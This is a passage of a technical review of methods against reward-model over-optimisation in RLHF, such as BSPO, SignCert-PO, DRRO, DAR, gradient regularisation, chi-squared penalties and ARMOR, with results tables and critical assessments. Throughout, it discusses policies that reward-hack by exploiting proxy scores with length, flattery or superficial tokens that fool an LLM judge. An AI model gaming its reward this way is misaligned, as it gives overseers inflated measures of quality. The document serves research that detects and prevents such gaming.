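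The strength of the penalty depends on PPO's parameter $\lambda$. If the critic predicts −15 after an unsupported token and an ordinary value one token later, the unsupported token has a large negative temporal-difference error and the next token has a large positive one. These errors partly cancel in the advantage, leaving a penalty of about $15(1-\lambda)$ on the unsupported token, which is 0.75 at $\lambda = 0.95$ and zero at $\lambda = 1$. Supported tokens keep their ordinary targets. Dai and colleagues prove that an idealised version of the method improves steadily until it reaches the best policy that uses only supported tokens.

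BSPO assumes that unsupported tokens are a sign of unreliable scores. To test this, Dai and colleagues collected responses from three PPO runs and paired each with a response from the initial model. The reward model agreed with the gold model on 72–76% of pairs when all the policy's tokens were supported, and on 58–62% otherwise. This is good evidence of a connection, but unsupported tokens also became more common as training went on, so some of the lower agreement may come from the policy having had longer to find the reward model's errors.

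A response can also be unlike anything in the data even when all its tokens are ordinary. For example, a 3,000-word answer to a simple question, or a flattering response, may consist entirely of sentences that look familiar. BSPO's responses stayed moderate in length in these experiments, though the method does not limit length directly.

In Dai and colleagues' plots, the gold reward kept rising under BSPO with all three sizes of reward model, while PPO and most of the other methods over-optimised. They also ran PPO with several KL coefficients and report, again with curves, that BSPO avoided over-optimisation at greater distances from the starting model. In a separate test with a 7-billion-parameter reward model trained on existing preference data, GPT-4o compared the responses of each policy with those of the initial model.

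| Method | Win rate after 79 steps | Win rate after 158 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Plain PPO | 50.8% | 46.8% |
| Minimum of an ensemble | 53.2% | 51.8% |
| BSPO | 57.5% | 61.5% |

The test did not include PPO with a KL penalty, so it doesn't show how much BSPO adds to the usual safeguard.

### Features that should not affect the score

A reward model can overrate a response because it learned to use a feature that has nothing to do with quality. Yang, Ding and colleagues (2024), in *Regularizing Hidden States Enables Learning Generalizable Reward Model for LLMs*, trace part of the problem to the start of training. The scoring layer is new and has random weights, so its first gradients can damage useful features that the network learned in pretraining. Their remedy keeps the original text-prediction layer and trains both layers together:

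$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{total}} = (1-\alpha)\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{reward}} + \alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{text}}$$

In the version that worked most reliably, the text loss falls when the network gives the preferred response a higher probability, so the network has to keep the features it needs to write good answers.

The next table gives the accuracy of 2-billion-parameter reward models trained on 40,000 comparisons. The prompts and responses in HHH-Alignment and MT-Bench differ in kind from the training data.

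| Test data | Ordinary reward model | Ensemble of three | Regularised reward model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same source as training | 68.8% | 69.9% | 71.5% |
| HHH-Alignment | 70.3% | 72.2% | 78.7% |
| MT-Bench | 69.1% | 71.1% | 73.0% |

With ten times as much data, the method's advantage over the ordinary reward model shrank on both unfamiliar sets, and the ensemble was slightly better on MT-Bench. The method takes less compute than an ensemble because it trains only one reward model.

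Yang and colleagues then trained a 2-billion-parameter policy with PPO, using reward models of 2 and 7 billion parameters and a 7-billion-parameter gold model. The gold reward declined early with the other reward models but kept rising with the regularised ones. Dai and colleagues used a similar text loss, with a small weight, in the reward models for all their methods, and plain PPO still over-optimised, which suggests that this protection has limits.

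InfoRM, which Miao and colleagues proposed in 2024, restricts how much information about a response can reach the score. An encoder turns the prompt and response into a probability distribution $q(z\mid x,y)$ over a short vector $z$, and the reward model computes the score from $z$. Training minimises

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{reward}} + \gamma\,\mathrm{KL}\bigl(q(z\mid x,y)\,\|\,\mathcal{N}(0,I)\bigr)$$

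The KL term is zero if $z$ is pure noise and grows as $z$ carries more information about the text. Keeping a feature therefore lowers the loss only if it improves the predictions enough to outweigh the increase in the KL term. This should remove features that only help the network memorise its training data. But if labellers consistently chose longer answers, length improves the predictions, so the model keeps it.

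Wang and colleagues tested an InfoRM penalty that took the score from the ordinary reward model and subtracted a deduction computed by a separate network with a bottleneck. The gold reward peaked at 0.87, below the 1.20 of plain PPO. Because the reward itself did not pass through the bottleneck, this is weak evidence about InfoRM as Miao and colleagues designed it.

### Limiting what a high score can earn

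Bounded reward shaping, which Fu and colleagues proposed in 2025, transforms the score before PPO uses it. One suitable function is the sigmoid of a response's lead over a reference response, $\sigma(r - r_{\text{base}})$. This is the Bradley–Terry probability that a person would prefer the response to the reference. A lead of 4 points gives a shaped reward of 0.98 and a lead of 8 gives 0.9997. The extra 4 points add less than 0.02 to the reward, so PPO gets only a weak training signal towards extreme scores.

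In the earlier example, the plain, good and overrated answers had proxy scores of 1, 2 and 4. With the plain answer as the reference, their shaped rewards are 0.50, 0.73 and 0.95.

| Reward used | $\beta$ | Plain | Good | Overrated | Average gold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original score | 0.8 (close to its best) | 39.2% | 58.4% | 2.4% | 1.51 |
| Shaped | 0.1 | 18.4% | 79.2% | 2.4% | 1.72 |
| Shaped | 0.02 | under 0.01% | 0.5% | 99.5% | −1.98 |

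Shaping improves the best achievable result here because it reduces the overrated answer's lead over the good answer more than the good answer's lead over the plain one. It also changes the scale of the reward, so a developer has to tune $\beta$ again. If $\beta$ is too small, training still favours the overrated answer. The sigmoid never changes the order of two responses to the same prompt, so it can't correct a wrong ranking and has no effect on best-of-$n$ sampling, which uses only the order.

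### Scores that a small error could overturn

In GRPO, a reward model's error does the most harm when it reverses the sign of a response's advantage. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ono, Ackermann and colleagues, 2026) calculates how much the reward model would have to change to reverse that sign.

The last layer of a reward model multiplies a response's feature vector $h$ by a vector of weights $w$. For a group of responses to one prompt with average features $\bar h$, the advantage of response $j$ is $A_j = w\cdot(h_j-\bar h)$. The smallest change in $w$ that brings the advantage to zero has length

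$$\Delta_j = \frac{|A_j|}{\lVert h_j-\bar h\rVert}$$

Their method, SignCert-PO, replaces each advantage with its worst case over all changes to $w$ of length up to $\epsilon$:

$$\tilde A_j = \Bigl(1-\frac{\epsilon}{\Delta_j}\Bigr)A_j$$

Suppose $\epsilon$ is 0.5 and two responses both have an advantage of 2. The first lies at a distance of 1 from the group's average features, so $\Delta$ is 2 and the new advantage is 1.5. The second is an outlier at a distance of 8, so $\Delta$ is 0.25 and the new advantage is −2. Training now makes the second response less likely.

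The correction also flips negative advantages, which is harder to justify. An outlier with an advantage of −2 gets +2, so the policy learns to write more responses like one that scored below average. The method sets $\epsilon$ so that a chosen share of the responses in each batch changes sign, and this share was 40% for the 1-billion-parameter Pythia model.

Ono and colleagues compared several remedies on Reddit summaries and AlpacaFarm's general instructions. The baseline was Dr.GRPO, a variant of GRPO that doesn't divide advantages by the group's standard deviation. AdvPO, an earlier method, estimates a reward model's uncertainty from the model's last layer and training data. The table gives win rates against reference answers.

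| Method | Pythia 1B, summaries | Qwen 1.5B, summaries | Pythia 2.8B, summaries | Qwen 3B, summaries | Qwen 1.5B, instructions | Qwen 3B, instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before RL | 15.7% | 27.3% | 25.2% | 35.6% | 37.8% | 47.9% |
| Dr.GRPO | 21.0% | 66.9% | 63.6% | 89.9% | 26.9% | 42.3% |
| UWO, three models | 6.1% | 59.6% | 38.1% | 81.8% | 38.3% | 46.9% |
| BSPO | 40.4% | 78.3% | 50.0% | 63.1% | 31.3% | 43.8% |
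| AdvPO | 47.0% | 58.1% | 69.1% | 90.0% | 36.0% | 48.6% |
| SignCert-PO | 60.0% | 66.0% | 72.0% | 91.2% | 48.6% | 50.8% |

SignCert-PO did best in five of the six settings, though by a small margin in some. The ensemble did worse than the baseline on every set of summaries but better on instructions. Its members were smaller than the single reward model to keep the total size similar, but larger members did not help on Pythia 1B either. Many of the results for UWO and BSPO come from a single seed.

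The largest gain, 39 points on Pythia 1B, comes from comparing policies at the end of training. By then, Dr.GRPO's gold reward had peaked at about 100 nats and fallen. Stopping early would have closed part of the gap, but its peak was still below SignCert-PO's final gold reward.

SignCert-PO also doesn't replace the KL penalty. With a weak penalty ($\beta = 0.001$), the gold reward collapsed under both SignCert-PO and Dr.GRPO. The improvement over Dr.GRPO was largest when the reward model was trained on few comparisons, and it shrank with more data. A training step on Pythia 1B took 7.5 seconds with or without SignCert-PO. The exact formula doesn't apply to PPO, because PPO gives each token its own advantage, and Ono and colleagues offer only an approximate version for it.

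### Protecting against regret

Wang and colleagues argue that a KL penalty limits the damage from a bad reward model but does not fix the model. They prefer to change the objective so that it allows for errors in the reward score.

Suppose that the scores $r_i$ of the possible responses to a prompt may be wrong by a total of $B$ points. Standard robust optimisation chooses the policy with the best worst-case reward:

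$$\max_\pi\;\sum_i \pi_i r_i - B\max_i \pi_i$$

Wang and colleagues minimise the worst-case regret, which is the shortfall from the policy that would have been best if the altered scores were true. This is equivalent to

$$\max_\pi\;\Bigl[\sum_i \pi_i r_i - \max_i\,(r_i - B\pi_i)\Bigr]$$

If three responses have scores of 3, 2 and 0 and $B$ is 2, ordinary reward maximisation always gives the first. An even split between the first two maximises the worst-case reward, while giving the first 75% of the time and the second 25% minimises the worst-case regret. The regret objective hedges less because it takes account of which response has the higher score.

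A language model has too many possible responses for this calculation, so the practical algorithm, distributionally robust regret optimisation (DRRO), adds a bonus to the rewards in GRPO. The bonus is largest for sampled responses with a high score and a low probability relative to the rest of the group. The assumed error $B$ grows with the KL divergence from the reference.

The experiments used a reward model with 184 million parameters and a larger one as the gold standard. The peak gold reward was 1.43 with DRRO, 1.27 with GRPO and 1.20 with PPO. Standard robust optimisation reached only 0.79, so hedging against the worst-case reward was far too cautious. The differences between most of the methods became small when the reward model agreed with the gold model on 95.2% of comparisons, up from 85.7% in the main test.

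These runs don't resolve the disagreement about the KL penalty, because none of them used one. Gao and colleagues' early-stopping result suggests that a penalised run would have reached about the same peak as plain PPO, but Ackermann and colleagues later found that the penalty helped even with early stopping. DRRO doesn't really repair the reward model, because it adds no information about what people want.

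Wang and colleagues prove that if the reward model ranks all responses correctly, DRRO does at least as well as standard robust optimisation, which is more cautious. But if the ranking is correct, always giving the top-ranked response is better still, so the theorem is not evidence that DRRO improves on ordinary optimisation.

### The remedies compared

The table gives one representative result for each remedy. Sizes are in billions of parameters, with the policy first and the reward model second.

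| Remedy | Sizes | Stand-in for true quality | Result | KL penalty in the baseline | Added cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum of an ensemble | 7, 7 | GPT-4o | beats PPO in 54% of comparisons | no | several reward models |
| PET | 1, 1 | Qwen 2.5 32B | 40.8% against 40.2% for PPO | yes | 64 responses per prompt while fine-tuning the reward model |
| BSPO | 7, 7 | GPT-4o | beats PPO in 63% of comparisons | no | an extra output layer and loss |
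| Regularised hidden states | 2, 2 or 7 | 7B reward model | gold reward rises where it fell before | not tested separately | an extra loss in reward-model training |
| InfoRM penalty | 0.5, 0.2 | 0.4B reward model | peak of 0.87 against 1.20 for PPO | no | a second small network |
| SignCert-PO | 1, 1 | 8B reward model | 60.0% against 21.0% for Dr.GRPO | yes, tuned | almost none |
| DRRO | 0.5, 0.2 | 0.4B reward model | peak of 1.43 against 1.20 for PPO | no | almost none, apart from tuning |

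Only PET and SignCert-PO have been compared numerically with a KL-penalised baseline, and SignCert-PO's baseline was not PPO. For PPO with a learned reward, the only figures for improvement over the usual penalty are therefore PET's gains of 0.6 points on summaries and 6.5 on film reviews. Dai and colleagues' curves suggest a larger gain for BSPO.

BSPO's computational overhead depends on the system. Dai and colleagues call it negligible compared with standard PPO, but Ono and colleagues measured steps that took 25–32% longer than with Dr.GRPO. The difference may come from the critic that BSPO needs, since Dr.GRPO doesn't have one.

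### Judging a remedy with another model

In most of these experiments, as in those of Gao and colleagues, the same gold model labels the comparisons and later scores the policy. If the gold model overrates long answers, that bias affects both the training labels and the final evaluation, so a remedy scores well for answers that people would find padded. In some of Yang and colleagues' runs, the proxy and gold models were both built from Mistral's 7-billion-parameter model, which makes shared errors even more likely.

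Tuning may also inflate the reported gains. Ono and colleagues chose every method's settings using the gold model's scores on the evaluation prompts. They tried six settings for SignCert-PO and three for BSPO, and did not tune the baseline's KL coefficient for the two larger policies. Wang and colleagues searched a grid of settings for DRRO but report a single setting each for BSPO and the InfoRM penalty. A developer who has only human comparisons can't tune against a gold model, and would probably gain less.

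An LLM judge that was not used for the labelling is a more independent check. BSPO outperformed plain PPO according to both a gold reward model and GPT-4o, which is stronger evidence than either result alone. The judge may still favour some of the same features as the reward model, such as detail or confidence. The film-review task avoids this problem because its true reward is known, but making text sound positive is much simpler than giving helpful answers.

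These five studies use human judgements only as labels for training and testing reward models, not to compare the trained policies. Yang and colleagues' gains on MT-Bench are therefore in predicting real people's choices on fixed responses, not on those of a policy trained to raise the score.

The results also vary between laboratories. BSPO gave the highest gold reward in Dai and colleagues' experiments. In Ono and colleagues' own implementation, it beat the baseline in four of six settings, and in Wang and colleagues' own implementation, it peaked at 0.96, below plain PPO. These differences may come partly from details of the code, but they are as large as the gains reported for most of these remedies, so a ranking from one study may not hold in another system.

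## Changing the update rule or the reference model

A developer can keep the same reward model and change how training updates the policy. Recent methods replace or combine clipping and the KL penalty, which PPO uses to limit changes to the policy, and some drop PPO altogether.

### Two restraints with different centres

Clipping keeps the policy near the version that generated the current batch, while the KL penalty keeps it near the starting model. He, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Stable Optimization and Reference Regularization in RLHF*, describe these constraints as two regions that coincide when training begins. As the policy moves away from the starting model, the regions overlap less, and high-reward policies outside the overlap become unreachable.

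This picture slightly overstates the restriction, because a large enough reward can outweigh the KL penalty. Whether the restriction is a fault also depends on the reward, because the excluded responses are ones the starting model hardly ever writes, and a learned reward model is least reliable on those.

He and colleagues replaced the single KL penalty with two, one for each centre:

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[r] - \beta\Bigl[w\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}) + (1-w)\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{old}})\Bigr]$$

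Here $w$, which they write as $\alpha$, is the weight on the starting model. The two penalties together equal one penalty towards an average of the two policies in log space:

$$\pi_{\text{mix}}(y) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)^{w}\,\pi_{\text{old}}(y)^{1-w}$$

Suppose a response has a probability of 0.1% under the starting model and 10% under the current policy. Its probability under the mixture is about 1% with equal weights and about 6.5% with $w = 0.1$. Using the mixture as the reference therefore reduces the penalty for keeping responses the policy has learned to favour.

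They trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2 model to give helpful answers. A 72-billion-parameter Qwen2 model supplied the reward and also judged the results.

| Method | Average reward | Wins against the starting model | Wins against PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 9.07 | 80.9% | – |
| Two KL penalties, no clipping | 9.52 | 88.4% | 58.5% |
| Two KL penalties with clipping | 9.58 | 90.4% | 60.4% |

The judge was also the source of the reward, so these win rates can't show whether over-optimisation occurred. The runs differed in other ways too, as PPO made four passes over each batch, while the new variants made one pass at three times PPO's learning rate.

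The penalty towards the starting model was also weaker in the new variants. If every update reached its exact optimum, repeated updates would bring the policy to

$$\pi(y) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/(w\beta)}$$

which is the optimum of an ordinary KL penalty with coefficient $w\beta$. The second penalty changes the route but not the destination. The product $w\beta$ was 0.006 without clipping and 0.009 with it, against 0.03 for PPO, and He and colleagues tried nothing below 0.01 for PPO. They did find that the new variants earned more reward at the same KL divergence, so a weaker penalty may not explain the whole gain.

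### Turning the update into supervised fine-tuning

He and colleagues' main method, dual-regularised advantage regression (DAR), keeps the two penalties but removes PPO's clipped objective and critic. The policy writes four responses to a prompt, and each response's advantage is its reward minus the average of the four, standardised across the batch. The policy then trains on its own responses as in supervised fine-tuning, with each response weighted by

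$$\left(\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y)}\right)^{w} e^{\hat A/\beta}$$

up to a maximum of 20. The first factor reduces the weight of responses that have become much more common than they were at the start.

The main tests used $w = 0.1$ and $\beta = 0.05$. If we ignore the first factor, a response only 0.15 standard deviations above average gets the maximum weight, and one 0.15 below gets a weight of 0.05. At these settings, DAR comes close to imitating the above-average responses and ignoring the rest.

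The next table gives win rates against the starting model, averaged over summaries, helpful answers and harmless answers. One language model supplied the reward and another judged the results.

| Policy | PPO | RLOO | GRPO | DAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2 7B | 78.8% | 83.5% | 85.2% | 92.4% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 65.0% | 76.7% | 75.2% | 82.6% |

DAR's gain was much smaller with a reward model trained on human preferences. Its length-adjusted win rate against the starting model on AlpacaEval was 54.2%, compared with 52.3% for RLOO and 50.5% for GRPO. He and colleagues left PPO out of this test because it had been sensitive to its settings and uncompetitive in earlier tests.

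The form of the update mattered as well as the objective. Optimising the same two-penalty objective with ordinary policy gradients caused the reward to collapse during training, and the PPO version varied more between seeds than DAR. Removing the starting model from the objective ($w = 0$) made answers needlessly long, and 8% of them never ended.

### Resetting the reference

A simpler way to move the centre of the KL penalty is to copy the current policy into the reference model at fixed intervals. Ackermann and colleagues tested these reference resets in a 2026 study of GRPO, using an 8-billion-parameter gold reward model to compare summaries. The table gives win rates against reference summaries of Reddit posts.

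| Method | Pythia 1B | Pythia 2.8B | Qwen 2.5 0.5B | Qwen 2.5 1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed reference | 62.2% | 68.5% | 54.1% | 82.5% |
| Reference resets | 78.1% | 76.4% | 70.2% | 82.0% |

In theory, resets should only weaken the penalty. If training reached the exact optimum in each of $i$ intervals, the final policy would equal the optimum for the original reference with a coefficient of $\beta/i$. But when Ackermann and colleagues lowered $\beta$ directly on the smaller Pythia model, no value worked as well as the resets. The benefit must therefore come from how training proceeds, which the formula for the optimum leaves out. This fits their earlier reweighting experiments, where most of the gain came with the new reference.

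The reward rose quickly after each reset and then levelled off. The gradient shrank only after that, and the reward model's loss on the policy's own responses fell with it. Resetting as soon as the reward stalls would miss this later phase.

### Why flatter solutions might keep the reward accurate

Ackermann and colleagues propose that over-optimised policies often sit on sharp peaks of the learned reward, where a small change makes the score drop. Gradient regularisation steers training away from such peaks by subtracting the squared size of the reward's gradient:

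$$\max_\theta\; J(\theta) - \gamma\,\lVert\nabla_\theta J(\theta)\rVert^2$$

where $J$ is the average proxy reward. At the exact top of a peak the gradient is zero, however sharp the peak is. But training with random samples keeps the policy a little to one side. At a distance of 0.1 from the top, the squared gradient is 0.01 on a peak with a curvature of 1, and 100 on a peak with a curvature of 100.

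The argument that flat solutions keep the reward model accurate then has two further steps. If small changes in the parameters barely affect the reward, small changes in a response should barely affect its score. And if two responses are nearly the same, their true quality should be nearly the same, so a large gap between their scores means that the reward model is wrong. Let $P$ be the share of response pairs that are very similar but differ in score by more than $K$, and let $D$ be the largest difference in true reward that such similar responses can have. The reward model's loss then exceeds that of the true reward by at least

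$$2\,\bigl(\sigma(K)-\sigma(D)\bigr)^2 P$$

With $K = 2$, $D = 0.1$ and $P = 10\%$, this is 0.025, a noticeable error on a scale where guessing gives 0.693.

The proof assumes that responses vary continuously with normally distributed noise, whereas text consists of separate tokens and has no obvious measure of distance. The argument also covers only sharp errors. If the reward rises slightly with every extra sentence or sign of agreement, the slope is smooth, and there is no reason to expect gradient regularisation to steer training away from it. Ackermann and colleagues acknowledge that the method could even favour a flat but wrong maximum.

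They compared it on general instructions with tuned versions of the usual penalty and of resets. GPT-4.1 nano supplied the preferences and judged the answers.

| Method | 0.5B | 1.5B | 3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| KL penalty | 16.9% | 27.6% | 52.8% |
| Reference resets | 17.4% | 27.1% | 49.2% |
| Gradient regularisation | 18.5% | 29.2% | 59.2% |

The advantage over the KL penalty is under two points at the two smaller sizes and over six at the largest. In repeats of the whole pipeline at 1.5 billion parameters with different reward models, gradient regularisation helped most with the weaker reward models, and resets did slightly better with the strongest.

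The differences were larger on school mathematics problems when a language model judged the answers. Gradient regularisation gave 41.0% accuracy at 0.5 billion parameters and 67.8% at 1.5 billion, compared with 24.2% and 55.5% with a KL penalty. In the unregularised runs, the gradient grew just as the policy began to exploit the judge. This is better evidence for the theory than the win rates are, since surplus brackets and invented tags are superficial changes that should not alter a score.

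The method adds little computation. In the reasoning experiments, regularisation raised the update time from 0.06 to 0.15 seconds per step, while generating responses took 7.4 seconds. But all these runs used a variant of GRPO with one update per batch, so nobody yet knows how the method interacts with PPO's critic and repeated passes over each batch.

### Averaging the weights of several policies

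*WARP* (Ramé, Ferret and colleagues, 2024) moves the reference model gradually, rather than in jumps as resets do, and also averages the parameters of separately trained policies. The method has three stages.

1. The reference for the KL penalty is a moving average of the policy's own parameters. At each step it takes 99% of its old value and 1% of the current policy, so after 100 steps the starting model still accounts for 37% of it.
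2. Several runs start from the same model, and the software merges their changes by spherical interpolation. Ordinary averaging of two changes at right angles gives a change only 71% as long as either, whereas spherical interpolation keeps the full length.
3. The merged model moves part of the way back towards the starting model. The result can serve as the starting model for another round.

The third stage lets the developer adjust the balance between high reward and closeness to the starting model without further training. *Model Soup for Better RLHF* gives a similar reason for averaging weights, which is that a frozen reference model confines the search to a narrow region of parameters.

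Ramé and colleagues report higher reward at a given KL divergence for 7-billion-parameter Gemma policies. They used a variant of REINFORCE, an older policy-gradient method without PPO's critic or clipping. Gao and colleagues found that equal KL divergence does not mean equal optimisation across methods, so this result doesn't show that there was less over-optimisation.

Interpolation also can't repair every failed run. When Wolf and colleagues tried something close to the third stage between rounds of PPO, their most over-optimised policies did not recover. WARP needs more compute too, because every round requires several complete reinforcement-learning runs.

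### Stopping each reward at a measured threshold

In *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF*, Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues (2024) aim for enough reward instead of as much as possible. They trained GPT-2 with PPO to write the next line of everyday conversations. One reward measured overlap with the real reply, and the other measured whether the reply had the same intent, such as informing or asking. The gold reward was an average of other metrics for quality and variety.

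When either reward was optimised alone, the gold reward rose and then fell. The proxy point is the value of the optimised reward at which the gold reward starts to fall. The best pair of values for the two rewards together differed from their separate proxy points, because the rewards are correlated and raising one changes the other. A developer who measured each proxy point separately would therefore stop optimising at the wrong values.

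One version of their method minimises the KL divergence from the starting model while requiring every reward to equal its threshold. Each reward has a weight, called a Lagrange multiplier, that rises during training while the reward is below its threshold and falls while the reward is above it. The weight can become negative, which pushes the reward back down. Another version only requires each reward to reach its threshold, so a reward can keep rising after passing it.

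With a single reward, the exact solution is $\pi_{\text{ref}}\,e^{\mu r}$, where $\mu$ is the multiplier. This is also the optimum of the KL-penalised objective with $\beta = 1/\mu$. A well-chosen $\beta$ would therefore give the same policy, but the constraint sets $\beta$ automatically. In the earlier invented example with plain, good and overrated answers, a threshold of 1.66 for the average proxy reward would give about the best possible gold reward, 1.51. A threshold of 2.03 would return the gold reward to its starting value.

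The method then depends on measuring the threshold, which requires access to the gold reward. To adapt it to a single learned reward model, Dai and colleagues first had to run PPO without a KL penalty and score its responses with their gold model. A threshold measured this way may also be too low. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, KL-penalised runs had a higher proxy reward than unpenalised ones at the same gold reward, so a run that also minimises KL divergence could stop before its gold reward peaks. Moskovitz and colleagues' alternative version searches for the thresholds during a single run, which saves computation but still requires querying the gold reward.

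### Chi-squared in place of KL

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, keep the starting model as the reference and change the measure of distance to the chi-squared divergence:

$$\chi^2(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}) = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)} - 1\right]$$

KL divergence averages the logarithm of the probability ratio, and chi-squared averages the ratio itself. If the policy is a million times as likely as the reference to write a response, that response counts as 13.8 in the first average and as a million in the second.

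Penalising chi-squared divergence changes the outcome for the rare, extreme errors behind Catastrophic Goodhart. In the heavy-tailed example, a policy that exploited the reward in one response out of 100 had a KL divergence of 0.15 nats from the reference, and one with rarer and more extreme exploits had a KL divergence of 0.0003 nats. Their chi-squared divergences are about 100,000 and 100 million, so making the exploits rarer and more extreme lowers the KL penalty but raises the chi-squared penalty. This protection holds if the scores have a finite variance under the reference model, because the gain in average score can't exceed their standard deviation times $\sqrt{\chi^2}$.

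Under a KL penalty, the optimal policy multiplies each response's reference probability by an exponential function of its reward. Under a chi-squared penalty, it multiplies that probability by a linear function of the reward, or by zero where the function would be negative. In the example with three answers, the overrated answer has a reference probability of 0.1%.

| Penalty and coefficient | Plain | Good | Overrated | Average proxy | Average gold |
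|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| KL, 0.5 | 21.1% | 66.7% | 12.2% | 2.03 | 1.30 |
| Chi-squared, 0.15 | 0% | 99.0% | 1.0% | 2.02 | 1.96 |
| Chi-squared, 0.01 | 0% | 89.7% | 10.3% | 2.21 | 1.59 |
| Chi-squared, 0.001 | 0% | 0% | 100% | 4.00 | −2.00 |

At nearly the same proxy reward, the chi-squared penalty gives a far better result, though it still fails if it is too weak. Its advantage depends on the overrated answer being rare in the reference model's responses. If the reference model already flatters the user in 20% of its responses, a policy that always flatters makes those responses only five times as likely, and its chi-squared divergence is only 4.

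Laidlaw and colleagues also prove a lower limit on the gain in true reward. Let $c$ be the correlation between proxy and true reward among the reference model's responses. Measured in standard deviations under the reference model, the gain in true reward is at least

$$\frac{1}{c}\Bigl(\text{gain in proxy reward} - \sqrt{(1-c^2)\,\chi^2}\Bigr)$$

The guarantee is usually too weak to be useful for whole responses. At a KL divergence of 10 nats, $\chi^2$ is at least 22,000. Even with a correlation of 0.8, the proxy reward would have to rise by about 89 standard deviations before the formula guaranteed any improvement.

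Laidlaw and colleagues' RLHF experiment used a large reward model as the true reward and a smaller one as the proxy. The median true reward over five seeds was 16.37 for the starting policy, 9.16 after training without a penalty, 16.81 with a KL penalty and 16.94 with a chi-squared penalty. The difference between the two penalties is about half the standard deviation across seeds for KL, so it is weak evidence that chi-squared is better. Results were more consistent across seeds with chi-squared. The large reward model was an imperfect standard, since they found that a policy could exploit it with enough optimisation.

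### Dropping PPO and the separate reward model

DPO and similar methods, which need neither PPO nor a separate reward model, solve the closed-form optimum for the reward. This gives $\beta\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ plus a term that cancels when one compares two responses to the same prompt. Putting the result into the reward model's loss turns it into a loss for the policy itself:

$$-\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_w)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w)} - \beta\log\frac{\pi(y_l)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l)}\right)$$

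DPO and similar methods have no separate reward score to exploit, but quality can still fall. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts. They used DPO and two variants, IPO and SLiC, with seven values of $\beta$ each, and had GPT-4 compare the models' summaries with those in the dataset. For all three methods, the win rate rose and then fell as the KL divergence grew. With weaker penalties, most runs of the largest model did best after a quarter of one pass through the data.

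The 1-billion-parameter model deteriorated almost at once. IPO was the most resistant method, with little or no decline at the largest model size. Gao and colleagues' law for PPO fitted the win rates well, but a quadratic in $\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}}$ fitted about equally well, so the fit is no evidence of a shared mechanism.

Rafailov and colleagues attribute the problem to the loss depending only on the probabilities of the responses in the comparisons. Suppose training lowers the preferred response from 10% to 1% and the rejected one from 5% to 0.01%. The loss improves because the preferred response is now 100 times as likely as the rejected one, up from twice as likely. But about 14 percentage points of probability have moved to other responses, and the loss does not depend on whether those are good. In a small artificial task with a single comparison, all three methods moved substantial probability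 to sequences outside the data.

Newer comparisons don't support abandoning reinforcement learning either. In Ackermann and colleagues' summarisation tests, GRPO with a fixed KL penalty beat DPO on all four models, by 0.5 to 16 points. Resetting DPO's reference model barely changed its results. In He and colleagues' first set of tests, DPO on a fixed dataset averaged 75.5% and PPO averaged 78.8%, but online DPO, which used fresh responses and new labels, reached 83.6%. So fresh responses explain some of PPO's advantage over ordinary DPO, although the online DPO runs also made more passes through the prompts.

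### Late decline with verifiable rewards

Replacing the learned reward with a program that checks answers removes the reward model's errors, but long training can still make the language model worse on new problems. In *ARMOR*, Huang, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 mathematics model with DAPO, a variant of GRPO without a KL penalty. Accuracy on the training problems kept rising, but accuracy on AIME 2024, a set of competition problems, peaked after about 140 steps and then fell.

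Huang and colleagues call this over-optimisation, though it is closer to overfitting. Both numbers measure correct answers and differ only in the problems used, so a flawed reward model can't be the cause.

In one set of experiments, training resumed from the best checkpoint with a KL penalty towards it. Coefficients of 0.001, 0.01 and 0.1 only delayed the decline, and a coefficient of 1 prevented it by almost stopping the model from learning. Stronger penalties sharply reduced the usual KL divergence but had much less effect on forward KL, which is large when the policy abandons solutions that the reference model still uses.

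Their remedy, ARMOR, puts such solutions back into training. For each problem, the reference model writes responses, and ARMOR's software adds a correct one to the group sampled from the policy. Training then optimises a mixture of the policy and the reference, which loosens clipping for tokens with high probability under the reference. Suppose a token has a probability of 0.01 under the old policy and 0.5 under the reference. With ordinary clipping at 0.2, the objective stops rewarding increases in the token's probability above 0.012. With a mixture of 90% policy and 10% reference, that limit rises to 0.023. The software also resets the reference from time to time.

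| Model and test | Best DAPO checkpoint | After ARMOR |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math 7B, AIME 2024 | 37.1% | 43.0% |
| Qwen2.5-Math 7B, AIME 2025 | 15.2% | 18.1% |
| Qwen3 8B, AIME 2024 | 37.0% | 48.1% |
| Qwen3 8B, AIME 2025 | 28.1% | 34.5% |

The 2025 results are the fairer test, because Huang and colleagues chose the checkpoints by their accuracy on AIME 2024. The share of problems solved at least once in 16 attempts also rose slightly on average for both models, so the gain in accuracy did not narrow the range of problems they could solve.

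Adding correct reference solutions alone kept training stable but at a lower accuracy. Using the mixture alone raised peak accuracy, but accuracy then collapsed. Adding reference solutions to stabilise training depends on knowing that they are correct. With a learned reward, the software could select a response only by its score, so it might add an overrated one to every group.
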